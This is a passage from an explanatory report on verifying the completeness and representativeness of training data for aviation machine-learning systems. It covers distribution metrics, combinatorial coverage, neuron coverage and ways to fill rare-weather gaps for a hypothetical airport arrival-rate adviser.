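| Climb or descend | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Turn | Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
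| Turn | Bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
| Turn | Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| Turn | Other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| Turn | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

The chi-squared test rejected every parameter, including the time to closest approach, which matches its uniform target almost perfectly. This is hard to avoid with such a large data set. If 1.97 million rows fall into 100 equally likely bins, each should hold 19,700, and typical differences of about 160 rows, or 0.8%, are enough for a rejection. The test is correct that the shares differ slightly, but they don't need to match that closely. Stefani and colleagues therefore stopped using it to decide whether data pass.

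An earlier project had trouble with the same test, chi-squared, on limited data. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 collaboration with Collins Aerospace, studied a neural network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings will last. Engineers compared the durations of different flight regimes with bell-shaped target distributions, mainly using chi-squared. As Stefani and colleagues summarise it, the test could reject data that looked like a good match, and its result depended on the chosen significance level. Small or empty bins also made it less reliable.

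The relative-altitude result shows that data can fill most of the bins without matching the target. Most of the simulated encounters had altitude differences below 500 feet, while the target spread them widely between −2,800 and 2,800 feet. The choice of target may explain part of this mismatch. The researchers say that realistic encounters also concentrate at small altitude differences, so a target based on real records might give a better result.

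They attribute much of the disagreement between D and V to empty bins, which raise D sharply. For the bearing data, this can't be the main reason. With 100 equally likely bins, an empty one adds only

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) ≈ 0.09

to a total of 1.12.

The published values of V are a more likely cause. By the printed formula, χ² = nV². For the climb-or-descend network's time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 gives a χ² of at most

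1,970,000 × 0.0013² ≈ 3.3

With 100 bins, the test rejects a match only if χ² is above about 123, but the researchers report that it rejected this one. The published V is therefore too small for the formula. The study's discussion mentions a further division by the degrees of freedom, which would make V about ten times smaller with 100 bins and explain most of the gap. Without it, V for relative altitude would be about 1.7 instead of 0.168, and the parameter would clearly fail on both measures. Anyone using the proposed limits for V should first establish which formula they apply to.

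### How nearly all the thunderstorms can disappear

The pass marks have a weakness that does not depend on this discrepancy, since the two versions of V are identical when there are only two bins. Suppose the adviser's developers run a filter that deletes hours with suspected sensor faults. The filter looks for sudden jumps in wind, pressure and visibility, which thunderstorms also cause. Thunderstorms should fill 2% of the records, but after filtering they fill only 0.2%, about 86 hours instead of 876. With one bin for thunderstorms and one for all other weather,

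D = 0.02 ln(0.02/0.002) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.998) ≈ 0.028

V = √(0.018²/0.02 + 0.018²/0.98) ≈ 0.13

D is "excellent", V is "good" and neither bin is empty, so the data pass even though nine tenths of the thunderstorm hours are missing. Dividing the other weather into more bins would not change the result, as long as the hours of other weather kept their proportions.

| Thunderstorm hours left | D | V | Any bin empty? | Result if "good" is enough |
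|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 86 | 0.028 (excellent) | 0.13 (good) | No | Pass |
| 1 | 0.12 (good) | 0.14 (good) | No | Pass |
| 0 | 0.18 (moderate) | 0.14 (good) | Yes | Fail |

Both measures give little weight to rare conditions. D multiplies each bin's logarithm by the bin's target share, so a tenfold shortage of thunderstorms adds only 0.046, and the small surplus of other weather cancels part of that. In V², an empty bin adds at most its target share, which is 0.02 for thunderstorms.

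This is why the rule against empty bins is necessary. Without it, a developer who accepted "moderate" results could use a record with no thunderstorms. The measures are even less useful for freezing rain, which should fill 0.05% of hours. A record without any has a D of about 0.003 and a V of about 0.02, both "excellent". The rule excludes both records, but a single hour of the missing condition would satisfy it.

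D for an empty bin also depends on the share that the developers assign to it. If they assign one in a billion instead of one in a million, D for the record without thunderstorms rises from 0.18 to 0.32, which changes the rating from "moderate" to "poor" even though the data are the same.

The chi-squared test would have easily detected the faulty filter, with a χ² of about 711 against a limit of 3.84. Developers could therefore keep the test and check the individual bins after a rejection, without treating every rejection as a failure.

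A more direct safeguard is to compare the distributions before and after each cleaning step. EASA lists the removal of presumed outliers as a possible source of error, and expects developers to make sure the data still meet their requirements after every transformation. Filling in missing values can also distort the data. EASA mentions using the mean of the data set as one method. If ice blocked a visibility sensor for an hour during freezing rain, this method would record good visibility for that hour.

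Developers can also test the check itself. EASA describes a general approach in which a method must give a high probability to data sets from the right distribution and a low probability to others. Similarly, the adviser's developers could delete most of the thunderstorms from a copy of their data and see whether the copy fails the check. With the proposed pass marks, it would still pass.

### Matching real frequencies or having enough rare cases

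Data that match the real mix contain few rare cases. To collect 100 hours of freezing rain at its natural frequency, the developers would need 200,000 hours of records, or nearly 23 years. They can instead raise the share of rare hours in the training data, for example by oversampling, but this makes the data less representative.

V heavily penalises adding extra examples of a rare condition. If thunderstorms make up 10% of the training data instead of the expected 2%, V is 0.57 and the data fail the check. If the developers delete every thunderstorm, V is only 0.14. Developers who wanted only a low V would therefore do better to delete the thunderstorms than to add more. D penalises the enriched data less, with a value of about 0.05.

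The usual answer is to set separate requirements for training and test data. Developers check the training data against their own target, such as 10% thunderstorms. One test set follows the real mix of conditions and is used to measure how well the adviser will perform on average. Another contains enough hours of each rare condition to give separate results for it. EASA wants developers to consider how representative the training, validation and test data are, so developers should explain why the training target differs from the real mix. Otherwise a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the difference is deliberate.

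Developers also need tighter limits for the conditions that matter most for safety. Stefani and colleagues propose such limits for safety-relevant parameters, and say that a formal case for certification will require them. The limits have to apply to individual bins rather than whole parameters, because even a complete lack of freezing rain barely changes D or V. For example, developers could require the test set with the real mix to contain between half and twice the target share of every safety-relevant condition. The filtered record would fail because it has only a tenth of the target share of thunderstorms.

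A limit based on shares works badly for the rarest conditions, because how often they occur in a given period depends heavily on chance. If an airport averages four ice storms every five years, and they occur independently, about 9% of five-year periods will have one or none. A record could therefore fall below the lower limit even though nobody had made a mistake. A minimum number of separate episodes works better here, because developers would then have to keep collecting data whatever the reason for the shortage.

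Stefani and colleagues suggest replacing their one-record rule with a minimum based on a power analysis, which calculates how many records are needed to detect a difference of a given size. The analysis should count storms instead of hours, for the same reason that chi-squared is too strict on hourly records.

The number of bins can also affect whether the data pass. Stefani and colleagues say that developers should not change it to get a pass. However, they used 20 bins for the other aircraft's speed because 100 would have left some bins with very few records. That is a sensible reason, but wide bins can hide gaps, such as a lack of dense fog. The adviser's developers should therefore place bin boundaries where the right decision changes, such as at 550 metres.

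Adding records to fill one gap changes the shares of other conditions, so developers have to repeat the comparison each time. They also need to separately check combinations, such as low visibility with a closed runway.

### What diversity scores add

Diversity scores try to measure how much the records in a bin differ from each other, which a count does not show. They need no target distribution.

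The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, estimates how many effectively different records a data set contains. Its users first choose a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical records and 0 for two completely different ones. They put the similarities between all n records in a square table and divide every entry by n. They then calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and behave rather like the shares of groups of similar records. The score is

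Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

with zero eigenvalues contributing nothing. It is 1 if all the records are identical and n if they are all completely different.

Suppose the four ice storms at the invented airport lasted 10, 6, 4 and 2 hours. If hours from the same storm are identical and hours from different storms have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are 10/22, 6/22, 4/22 and 2/22, and the score is about 3.5. Adding ten more hours from the longest storm raises the number of records from 22 to 32 but lowers the score to 2.8, because most of the records now come from that storm. Adding a single hour from a fifth storm instead would raise the score. In real data, the similarity between hours falls between these extremes, but the score can still help reveal a bin that looks full because of a single event.

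Developers should calculate the score separately for each rare condition. The full five-year record has only 22 hours of freezing rain, so including them could raise the score by less than 1%. A high overall score might only mean that the sunny days had many different temperatures. The score also doesn't show whether the mix is right, since a dataset with equal hours of every kind of weather would score very well.

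EASA mentions a related technique, entropy-based analysis, which can identify parts of a data set that probably need more examples because they are so complex. It warns that how useful the result is depends on what the developers calculate the entropy from. Another technique compares individual samples in two data sets and can show whether the test data contain anything like the storms in the training data. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes trials of methods for assessing completeness and representativeness on aviation data. None of the methods measured either property directly.

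A diversity score is also only as good as its similarity function. A function that ignores the runway surface, as the adviser's ODD did, would treat a frosty morning with icy runways as nearly the same example as an ordinary frosty morning.

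## Checking that combinations of conditions are covered

A data set can match the target for every parameter and still lack the combinations that cause the most trouble. The invented five-year record below has thunderstorms in 2% of hours, a closed runway in 3% and a strong crosswind (above 25 knots) in 1%, exactly matching the frequencies given in the ODD.

| Hours in five years | Both runways open, light crosswind | Both open, strong crosswind | One closed, light crosswind | One closed, strong crosswind |
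|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderstorm | 841 | 9 | 26 | 0 |
| Other weather | 41,220 | 416 | 1,275 | 13 |

Every pair of these conditions occurs somewhere in the record, but no hour has a thunderstorm, a closed runway and a strong crosswind together. If the three were independent, the developers should expect

43,800 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.26 hours

or about 16 minutes in five years. Thunderstorms bring gusts, so the true figure is probably higher, but an empty cell would be no surprise.

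The adviser can't infer the right rate for that cell from the pairs. Suppose the two runways point in different directions, and a 30-knot wind blows across the main one. In a storm, the main runway is wet, which lowers the aircraft's crosswind limit below 30 knots, so they switch to the second runway. If the second runway closes in dry weather, they can still land on the main one, because 30 knots is within their limit for a dry surface. But if it closes during a storm, nobody can land. A model that had learned to cut the rate somewhat for each condition might still recommend a dozen arrivals.

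### Counting pairs and triples

Take six of the adviser's parameters, such as weather, visibility, crosswind, runway closures, runway surface and scheduled arrivals, and cut each into four bins. With k parameters and v bins each, the number of combinations of t values from different parameters is

C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters out of k.

| What the developers check | Calculation | Number to cover |
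|---|---|---|
| Single values | 6 × 4 | 24 |
| Pairs of values | 15 × 16 | 240 |
| Triples of values | 20 × 64 | 1,280 |
| Full combinations | 4⁶ | 4,096 |

Four records can cover all 24 single values. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues calculate in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that such a set may contain only a quarter of the pairs (60) and a sixteenth of the triples (80). A set that covers every pair must contain at least a quarter of the triples (320). Data that pass EASA's example check of pairs could therefore lack all of the other 960 triples.

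A coverage percentage also needs a definition. Suppose each of the 15 pairs of parameters lacks one of its 16 combinations of values. What Kuhn and colleagues call simple coverage counts only the pairs of parameters with every combination present, so it is 0%. Total coverage counts individual combinations, so it is 94%, because 225 of the 240 are present. A reviewer should ask for the list of missing combinations as well as the percentage.

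### From crop trials to software tests

*Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to crop trials that the statistician Ronald Fisher and others designed in the 1920s to vary several factors at once. In the 1980s, software testers inspired by Genichi Taguchi's work borrowed such plans, in which every pair of settings appears equally often. Keizo Tatsumi pointed out in 1987 that a software test needs each pair only once, and that testers must leave out invalid pairs, such as a web browser on an operating system that can't run it. Test plans that follow this looser rule are called covering arrays. For one system with nine settings, testing every combination would take 172,800 tests, but 29 are enough to cover every pair.

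Testing every pair of conditions can miss some failures. Between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied which conditions had triggered real software failures, including 15 years of medical device recalls. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that failed only when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Most failures needed only one or two conditions, progressively fewer needed three or more, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore argues that testing all combinations of four to six values can be "effectively exhaustive".

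Testers can also measure the coverage of existing tests, which is closer to the situation of developers with an archive. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had designed the tests without considering combinations, yet for 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every combination of values.

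These results are about programs that people wrote. A programmer's mistake is often in a line of code that runs only under certain conditions, so one test that meets those conditions can expose it. A neural network has no such lines, and the NIST studies give no reason to expect that its errors depend on at most six inputs. The FAA also requires testers of life-critical software to show that each condition in a logical expression can change the result. Kuhn and colleagues prove that such tests cover at least three quarters of the pairs of conditions in an expression and half of the triples, but a trained network contains no such expressions to test.

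Robotics provides some direct evidence on training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, giving 64 possible tasks. After training on four tasks that included every object, container and button, it succeeded on less than 1% of the others. After training on 16 tasks that covered every object-container, object-button and container-button pair exactly once, it succeeded on 78.2% of the other 48. Training on all 64 tasks gave an overall success rate of 78.6%.

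This is encouraging for anyone who can't collect every combination, but those three choices were independent, so the right way to press a button didn't depend on which object the robot had just put down. In another experiment, the right container for the first object depended on where the second one had to go. When the researchers kept 12 training tasks but had them cover fewer pairs of the linked instructions, the robot made more mistakes on new tasks. Storms, wet runways and crosswinds are linked in a similar way, so covering pairs of these conditions is probably not enough.

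### The German Aerospace Center's method

EASA doesn't explain how to keep the number of combinations manageable when developers count the records in each. In April 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues published a method intended to do this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They start by grouping parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. This leaves fewer parameters to combine, but it can hide distinctions that affect safety. For example, light freezing rain may disrupt an airport more than heavy ordinary rain. The researchers recommend temporarily splitting the groups again to check that no new dangerous behaviour appears.

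The developers then analyse how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics, while others are statistical and must be estimated from data. The developers then turn these dependencies into constraints, which remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They may remove a combination that is merely unlikely only if the certification authority agrees. This restriction would greatly affect the adviser, because most dependencies in weather are statistical.

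In the six-parameter example, the single constraint ruling out dense fog with a strong crosswind removes 4⁴ = 256 of the 4,096 combinations. If the developers set that constraint because they forgot about blowing snow, they would wrongly exclude all 256.

After applying the constraints, the developers cut each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more for safety. They then count the combinations that contain at least one record:

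coverage = combinations with a record / all remaining combinations

The method requires a result of 1. Otherwise the software lists the empty combinations, and the developers create scenarios for them and count again. The method is meant for parameters with a natural order, such as temperature. Weather regimes and failed landing aids have no such order, so developers would have to treat them separately.

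### Results for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, the climb-or-descend system from their study of distributions, using the same 1.97 million rows of data. They skipped the grouping step because there were only five parameters.

| Parameter | Bins at first | Bins after fixing two parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Height difference between the aircraft | 100 | 100 |
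| Own climb rate | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's climb rate | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

They then applied two constraints. One removes height differences that the aircraft can't close in the time left. A near-collision means coming within 100 feet vertically, and the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second. With τ seconds left, the largest height difference that matters is therefore

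h_max = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, it reaches or exceeds 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD, so the constraint removes nothing. The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the pilot's aircraft is below the other aircraft and descending, or above it and climbing.

Before the constraints were applied, the data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. Together the constraints cut the total to 76,416, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. The constraints therefore removed more than two thirds of the combinations the data had covered, perhaps because a successful manoeuvre leaves the aircraft moving apart. The researchers expected low coverage from these simulations. Each covered combination contained about 300 rows on average, so the size of the data set was a poor guide to its variety.

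### What the smaller space leaves out

Fixing the two parameters, which was a choice about what to study, made the space 288 times smaller and accounted for 99.8% of the combinations removed. The constraints removed the rest, making the space a further 2.5 times smaller.

Fixing the other aircraft's climb rate is reasonable for these simulations, in which it always flew level. But the stated ODD includes climb and descent rates of up to 3,200 feet a minute, so even complete coverage of the smaller space would not include climbing or descending traffic.

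The case for holding the previous advice constant is weaker. Stefani and colleagues argue that this parameter keeps the advice consistent from one moment to the next and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. However, it is an input and can change the output. For example, the system might give good advice when it has issued no previous instruction but bad advice when it has just told the pilot to descend. Developers could cover all 76,416 remaining combinations while testing as little as 0.14% of the original 55 million.

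The rule about diverging encounters also removes more combinations than the physics justifies. Based on the published ranges, the height limit alone would leave about 152,800 combinations, so the diverging rule removes roughly half of those. The researchers call these encounters non-critical because the aircraft are moving apart, but they can start to converge after a manoeuvre.

Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 600 feet below the other and descending, with 24 seconds left. The rule excludes this state. If the system wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, the aircraft gains

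25 × 24 = 600 feet

and reaches the other's height at the moment of closest approach. (This ignores the second or two needed to stop descending, which a slightly steeper climb would make up.) Once the aircraft is climbing, its state is back among the combinations that developers have to cover, but the decision to climb was made outside them. The height constraint allows for this danger because it asks how far the aircraft could move. The diverging rule considers only how it is moving now. Dropping the rule would double the work, but it would support the researchers' claim that the method discards no safety-relevant combination much better.

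Filling every bin does not show that the system is safe. A record in a bin shows that a simulation reached those conditions, but the system may still have given the wrong advice there. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this, describing coverage as necessary for safety but not sufficient. For the adviser, developers would also want several separate weather episodes in each important bin.

A study of automated driving suggests that such counts can be only loosely related to errors. In *What Did I Learn*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) trained a model that plans a car's path on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They scored each Boston scene by how often its combination of features, such as an intersection with a vehicle ahead, occurred in the Singapore data, and lowered the score for complex scenes. The correlation between this score and the rate of badly wrong paths was about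 −0.10, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The score used only nine features, so a more detailed description of the scenes might predict errors better. A model can also handle a rare scene correctly, for example by waiting behind a stopped car.

### Hulls, spheres and density estimates

Counting bins also becomes impractical as parameters are added. Nine parameters with four bins each give 262,144 combinations, six times the number of hours in the five-year record. Geometric measures and density estimates avoid bins but have other problems.

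| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | With more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs or triples of bins | Which small combinations are absent | Gaps that need more conditions at once | Grows slowly enough to stay practical |
| Convex hull | The outer boundary of the data | Holes inside the boundary | Becomes expensive to calculate, and most new points fall outside |
| Spheres around records | The region close to some record | Depends on the chosen radius | Each sphere fills a shrinking share of the space |
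| Density estimate | Where records are sparse | Whether a sparse region is dangerous or just unusual | Needs far more data, or smooths over gaps |

A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains every record. If the records include calm fog and windy clear weather, the hull also includes the moderately windy mist in between, whether or not it ever occurred. With many parameters, the hull can instead leave out parts of the ODD, because it fills a box-shaped ODD only if there is a record at every corner. A box has 64 corners with six parameters and more than a million with twenty.

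One method draws a sphere around each record and counts the space inside as covered. Stefani and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Hirschle and colleagues, which found that the result depends heavily on the radius and that the estimated coverage can exceed 100%. That can happen if the method counts the overlap between spheres more than once. With many dimensions, spheres also leave most of the space empty. The largest circle that fits inside a square fills 79% of it, but the equivalent sphere fills only 8% of a six-dimensional cube and 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one.

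Hirschle and colleagues propose kernel density estimation as a more scalable way to find sparse regions. This method spreads each record out into a small hill and adds the hills together. It too needs enough nearby records to give a useful local estimate. If records were spread evenly over six parameters, a box containing 1% of them would have to span

0.01^(1/6) ≈ 46%

of every parameter's range. That is hardly local, since it could put fog and clear weather in the same box. Real weather is less of a problem than evenly spread data because its variables move together. But the estimate is still least reliable where records are fewest, which is where the developers need it most.

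### The dispute over neuron coverage

Other measures are based on activity inside the trained model. The best known is neuron coverage, which the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines as the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. Its inventors modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Both help testers find parts of the network or program that no test has used.

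However, neuron coverage checks each neuron separately, just as a simple data check looks at each parameter separately. Tests with storms may activate some neurons and tests with runway closures may activate others, without any test activating both groups together. High scores are also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports that corner-case behaviour can still appear after coverage reaches 100%.

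Defenders of the approach have responded with finer measures. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and checks whether the tests reach them all. Another applies combinatorial testing to the neurons in each layer. *NPC* (2022) objects that it is unclear how such measures relate to how a network makes decisions, and proposes tracking paths of neurons that reflect its decision logic. Finer measures are harder to satisfy, but the number of combinations to cover still grows with the size of the network. A small network of 100 neurons, each either on or off, has 19,800 possible pairs of neuron states.

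Higher coverage may not help testers find the errors a model makes in rare weather. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs, which would include data recorded in an ice storm. The studies did find a positive correlation for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the model. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness.

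Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) continue the dispute in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, which examines Neural Coverage, a leading measure that its inventors had supported with strong test results. They object that adding a test can lower the score and that running the same tests in a different order can change it. A safety claim that depended on test order would be hard to defend. Kim and colleagues also question how the original experiments ranked the sets of tests.

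Testers can also measure coverage in the network's feature space, its internal representation of the inputs, as *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) does. This measure could reveal that a network represents two different conditions in nearly the same way, which a count of input bins can't show. Stefani and colleagues regard input-space and feature-space coverage as complementary.

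### What MLEAP found when it tried the methods

The EU-funded MLEAP project made the broadest practical comparison of methods for assessing data. Its members found more than 80, selected about 20 for testing and tried some of those on aviation tasks, as they reported at an event held by EASA (2024). The tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. The project also identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. Ideally a method would isolate each factor, but the MLEAP Consortium reports that none of those tested isolated even a subset. All the methods needed rigorous expert analysis.

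| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Plotting the data in fewer dimensions | After the team added altered copies of damage photographs, the points were denser but spread over a smaller area, which it read as better completeness and worse representativeness |
| Searching for uncovered patterns | Useful for completeness with a few categorical parameters, but dependent on a chosen threshold and tested mostly on simple data sets |
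| Comparing speech recordings by numerical summaries | None of the four kinds of summary captured the meaning of what people said |
| Neuron coverage | The patterns looked the same with and without the altered photographs, which the team took to mean that the model had not learned from them |
| Measures of feature space | Worked on handwritten digits, but one of them found no usable boundary for aircraft damage |

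A check with Cleanlab, a widely used tool for finding data errors, shows why the experts are needed. There were 28 photographs of lightning damage for training, 6 for validation and 3 for testing. Cleanlab flagged two near-duplicates and one image of an odd size, and found none that were blurred or too dark. The checks found little wrong with the data, even though three test photographs are too few to judge a damage detector.

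The search for uncovered patterns is the most relevant method for the adviser. It looks for the simplest descriptions of what is missing. In the record at the start of this section, it would report "thunderstorm, one runway closed, strong crosswind", because each pair of these conditions occurs but all three never occur together. It would not also list that gap separately for each temperature and time of day. The developers still have to choose the threshold, which is the number of records a pattern needs to count as covered.

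### Later tools and a workable check

Tools published since MLEAP are better at listing missing combinations, but they still rely on judgement. The German Aerospace Center's method lists every empty bin once experts have chosen the parameters, constraints and bin widths. An earlier framework, CACTus, also uses combinatorial testing and expert judgement to reduce an operational design domain (ODD) to a manageable set of scenarios, but it doesn't measure whether the data cover conditions in the right proportions. In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues wrote that the literature still lacked a comprehensive process for showing both completeness and representativeness.

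NIST offers free software for measuring combinations in existing data, and its newer measures compare how often each combination appears in two groups of records. Kuhn and colleagues list machine-learning classification among the uses. The adviser's developers could compare the hours when it recommended a bad rate with those when it did well. A combination that is much more common in the bad hours would be a good place to look for a cause, but the developers would learn nothing from this comparison about combinations that never occurred.

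Developers don't have to check every parameter to the same depth. NIST's test-generation software, as Kacker and colleagues describe it, can cover pairs in general and larger combinations for a few related parameters. For the adviser, weather, crosswind, runway closures and runway surface clearly affect each other. The developers could require all 4⁴ = 256 combinations of these four, less any that are impossible. That already includes every pair among them. Visibility and scheduled arrivals add nine more pairs of parameters, with 16 combinations each:

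256 + 9 × 16 = 400

This is about a tenth of the 4,096 full combinations, and it includes the storm with a closed runway and a strong crosswind. A meteorologist and an experienced controller can review a list of 400 in a few days, marking each empty entry as impossible, outside the ODD or missing. They should also look for links that the four chosen parameters leave out. For example, a closed runway may matter little at night but cause long queues in the morning peak, and a storm would make those queues worse. That combination includes scheduled arrivals.

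## Filling gaps with collected, simulated and synthetic data

Reviewing the combinations gives the developers a list of conditions that belong in the ODD but are missing from the archive. For the adviser, these might include freezing rain with a closed runway, and a thunderstorm with a closed runway and a strong crosswind. The developers can collect more real records, give extra weight to those they have, simulate the condition, generate extreme weather with a forecasting model, or remove the condition from the ODD. They should usually try these in that order, because real records need the fewest assumptions and removing a condition leaves users without help when it occurs.

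### Longer archives and measurement campaigns

The invented airport had four ice storms in five years. At that rate, developers who want ten would have to wait another 7.5 years on average. Older records are quicker to use, if the airport has them. The weather station's 30-year log should contain about 24 ice storms, but the adviser also needs data on how many aircraft landed during them, and landing rates from 25 years ago reflect different aircraft, landing aids and de-icing equipment. Developers can judge how much this matters by comparing old and current landing rates in a common condition such as fog. If the airport landed 24 aircraft an hour in fog both then and now, its old rates for ice storms may still apply. If it used to land 18, those rates are probably too low.

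A measurement campaign can record a condition in more detail than an archive, but only if the condition occurs during the campaign. *Machine Learning for Visibility Range Forecasting and Classification* (Devoto, 2026) describes a trial at Cardington in England, where the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory tested sensors for autonomous vehicles in several kinds of weather. Other instruments recorded fog, droplet sizes and rainfall. The trial ran from February 2022 to June 2024. A campaign of that length at the invented airport would record about two ice storms.

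Data-collection campaigns suit cameras and other sensors best, because one foggy night can produce thousands of images, while the adviser gets only one landing rate per hour. Pathfinder flights can add a few outcomes in storms. But no airport will land extra aircraft on ice to find the limit, so developers can't deliberately collect the most dangerous cases.

### Records from other airports

Pooling data from airports where the condition is common is often the fastest way to get more episodes. Ten airports with four ice storms each would supply 40 storm records. But if the airports are close together, many of those records may describe the same storm, so developers should count distinct storms.

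A pattern is most likely to carry over if it depends on the physics of the air. The Dubai forecasts showed this for heavy rain, and fog also forms in similar ways in many places. Cerda Castillo (2025), in *Geographic Transferability of Machine Learning Models for Short-Term Airport Fog Forecasting*, notes that many fog models fail at new sites because they rely on location-specific inputs. Cerda Castillo trained a model on data from Santiago, Chile, without giving it the airport's coordinates, then applied it without retraining to Puerto Montt, San Francisco and London Heathrow. The model's 19 inputs describe such things as recent trends and the angle of the sun, and it issued an alert whenever its predicted probability of fog reached 0.5.

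Cerda Castillo used the same threshold everywhere to make the sites comparable, but says that each airport would need its own in operation. One reason is that fog is more common at some airports. Suppose certain readings are 20 times as likely before fog as at other times. At an airport with fog in 5% of hours, the odds of fog after those readings are

(0.05 / 0.95) × 20 ≈ 1.05

which is a probability of 51%. At an airport with fog in 0.5% of hours, the same readings imply a probability of only 9%. A model trained at the foggier airport would state 51% at both and give many false alarms at the other.

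Airport layout and procedures carry over less well. Fog may reduce capacity at an airport with two close parallel runways by preventing simultaneous landings, which an airport with one runway never has. A valley can trap fog that would soon clear on a plain. One airport may stop landings to treat an icy runway, while another may keep a second runway open. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) tries to separate the general from the local in a model that generates aircraft trajectories. The researchers trained the model on Zurich data and adapted it to Dublin with between 0 and 100% of the Dublin data. They used each flight's direction, ground speed and altitude, but not its latitude and longitude, to keep the model from learning Zurich's geography. *Queue up for takeoff* (2025) reports some evidence that leaving out region-specific inputs also helps a flight-delay model trained on US data work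 in Europe.

Studies of aircraft moving on the ground show that training one model on data from several airports can improve or reduce accuracy. *Amelia* (2024) found that predictions at airports outside the training data improved significantly as the number and variety of training airports increased. In *DESCENT* (2026), a model trained on ten airports beat the single-airport models at New York's JFK and at New Orleans, but lost the most accuracy at Anchorage and Los Angeles, which the researchers attribute to highly unusual operations there. Such losses are not inevitable. In one *Amelia* experiment, a shared model did better at both airports than models trained on each alone.

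The adviser's developers could pool data from different airports by expressing each landing rate as a share of that airport's clear-weather rate. Suppose another airport lands 90 aircraft an hour in clear weather, 54 in fog and 36 in freezing rain. Its rate in fog is 60% of normal, the same as the invented airport's 24 out of 40. Its 40% in freezing rain is then a reasonable first estimate for the invented airport, which gives 16 landings an hour. If the other airport's rate in fog were 80% of normal, the two would clearly operate differently, and its figure for freezing rain would be much less useful.

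More data may also be the wrong solution. *Physics-Informed Lightweight Machine Learning for Aviation Visibility Nowcasting Across Multiple Climatic Regimes* (2025), which tested short-range visibility forecasts at 11 airports, concludes that the main limitation was the match between what the model learned to predict and how far ahead users needed the prediction, rather than the amount of data or the size of the model. Developers should check this match before paying for more years of records.

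### Giving rare records more weight

If the developers can't get more episodes soon, they can make the existing ones count for more in training. In a weighted loss, each record i has a weight wᵢ:

L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on that record. Suppose the 22 hours of freezing rain get a weight of 50 and all others a weight of 1. Freezing rain then makes up

(22 × 50) / (22 × 50 + 43,778) ≈ 2.5%

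of the total weight. An adviser that fails in half of those hours now adds about 1.2 percentage points to the loss, where it used to add 0.025. Training can no longer ignore the failures.

Oversampling does the same thing by repeating records. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the two methods are mathematically equivalent in expectation. Repeating the 22 hours fifty times gives 1,100 rows, but they still come from four storms, and 500 of them come from the longest one. The rows' Vendi score would remain about 3.5. If all four storms arrived at night, the repetition could reinforce a false link between freezing rain and night-time in the model.

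*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested how methods perform when the rare cases in use differ from those in training. On a data set of celebrity photographs, an existing method, PDE, did slightly better on the rarest group than the researchers' own method. When they changed the mix of pictures within that group, PDE's performance fell by about 34.7%. The adviser's performance could fall in a similar way in a fifth ice storm that differs from the first four.

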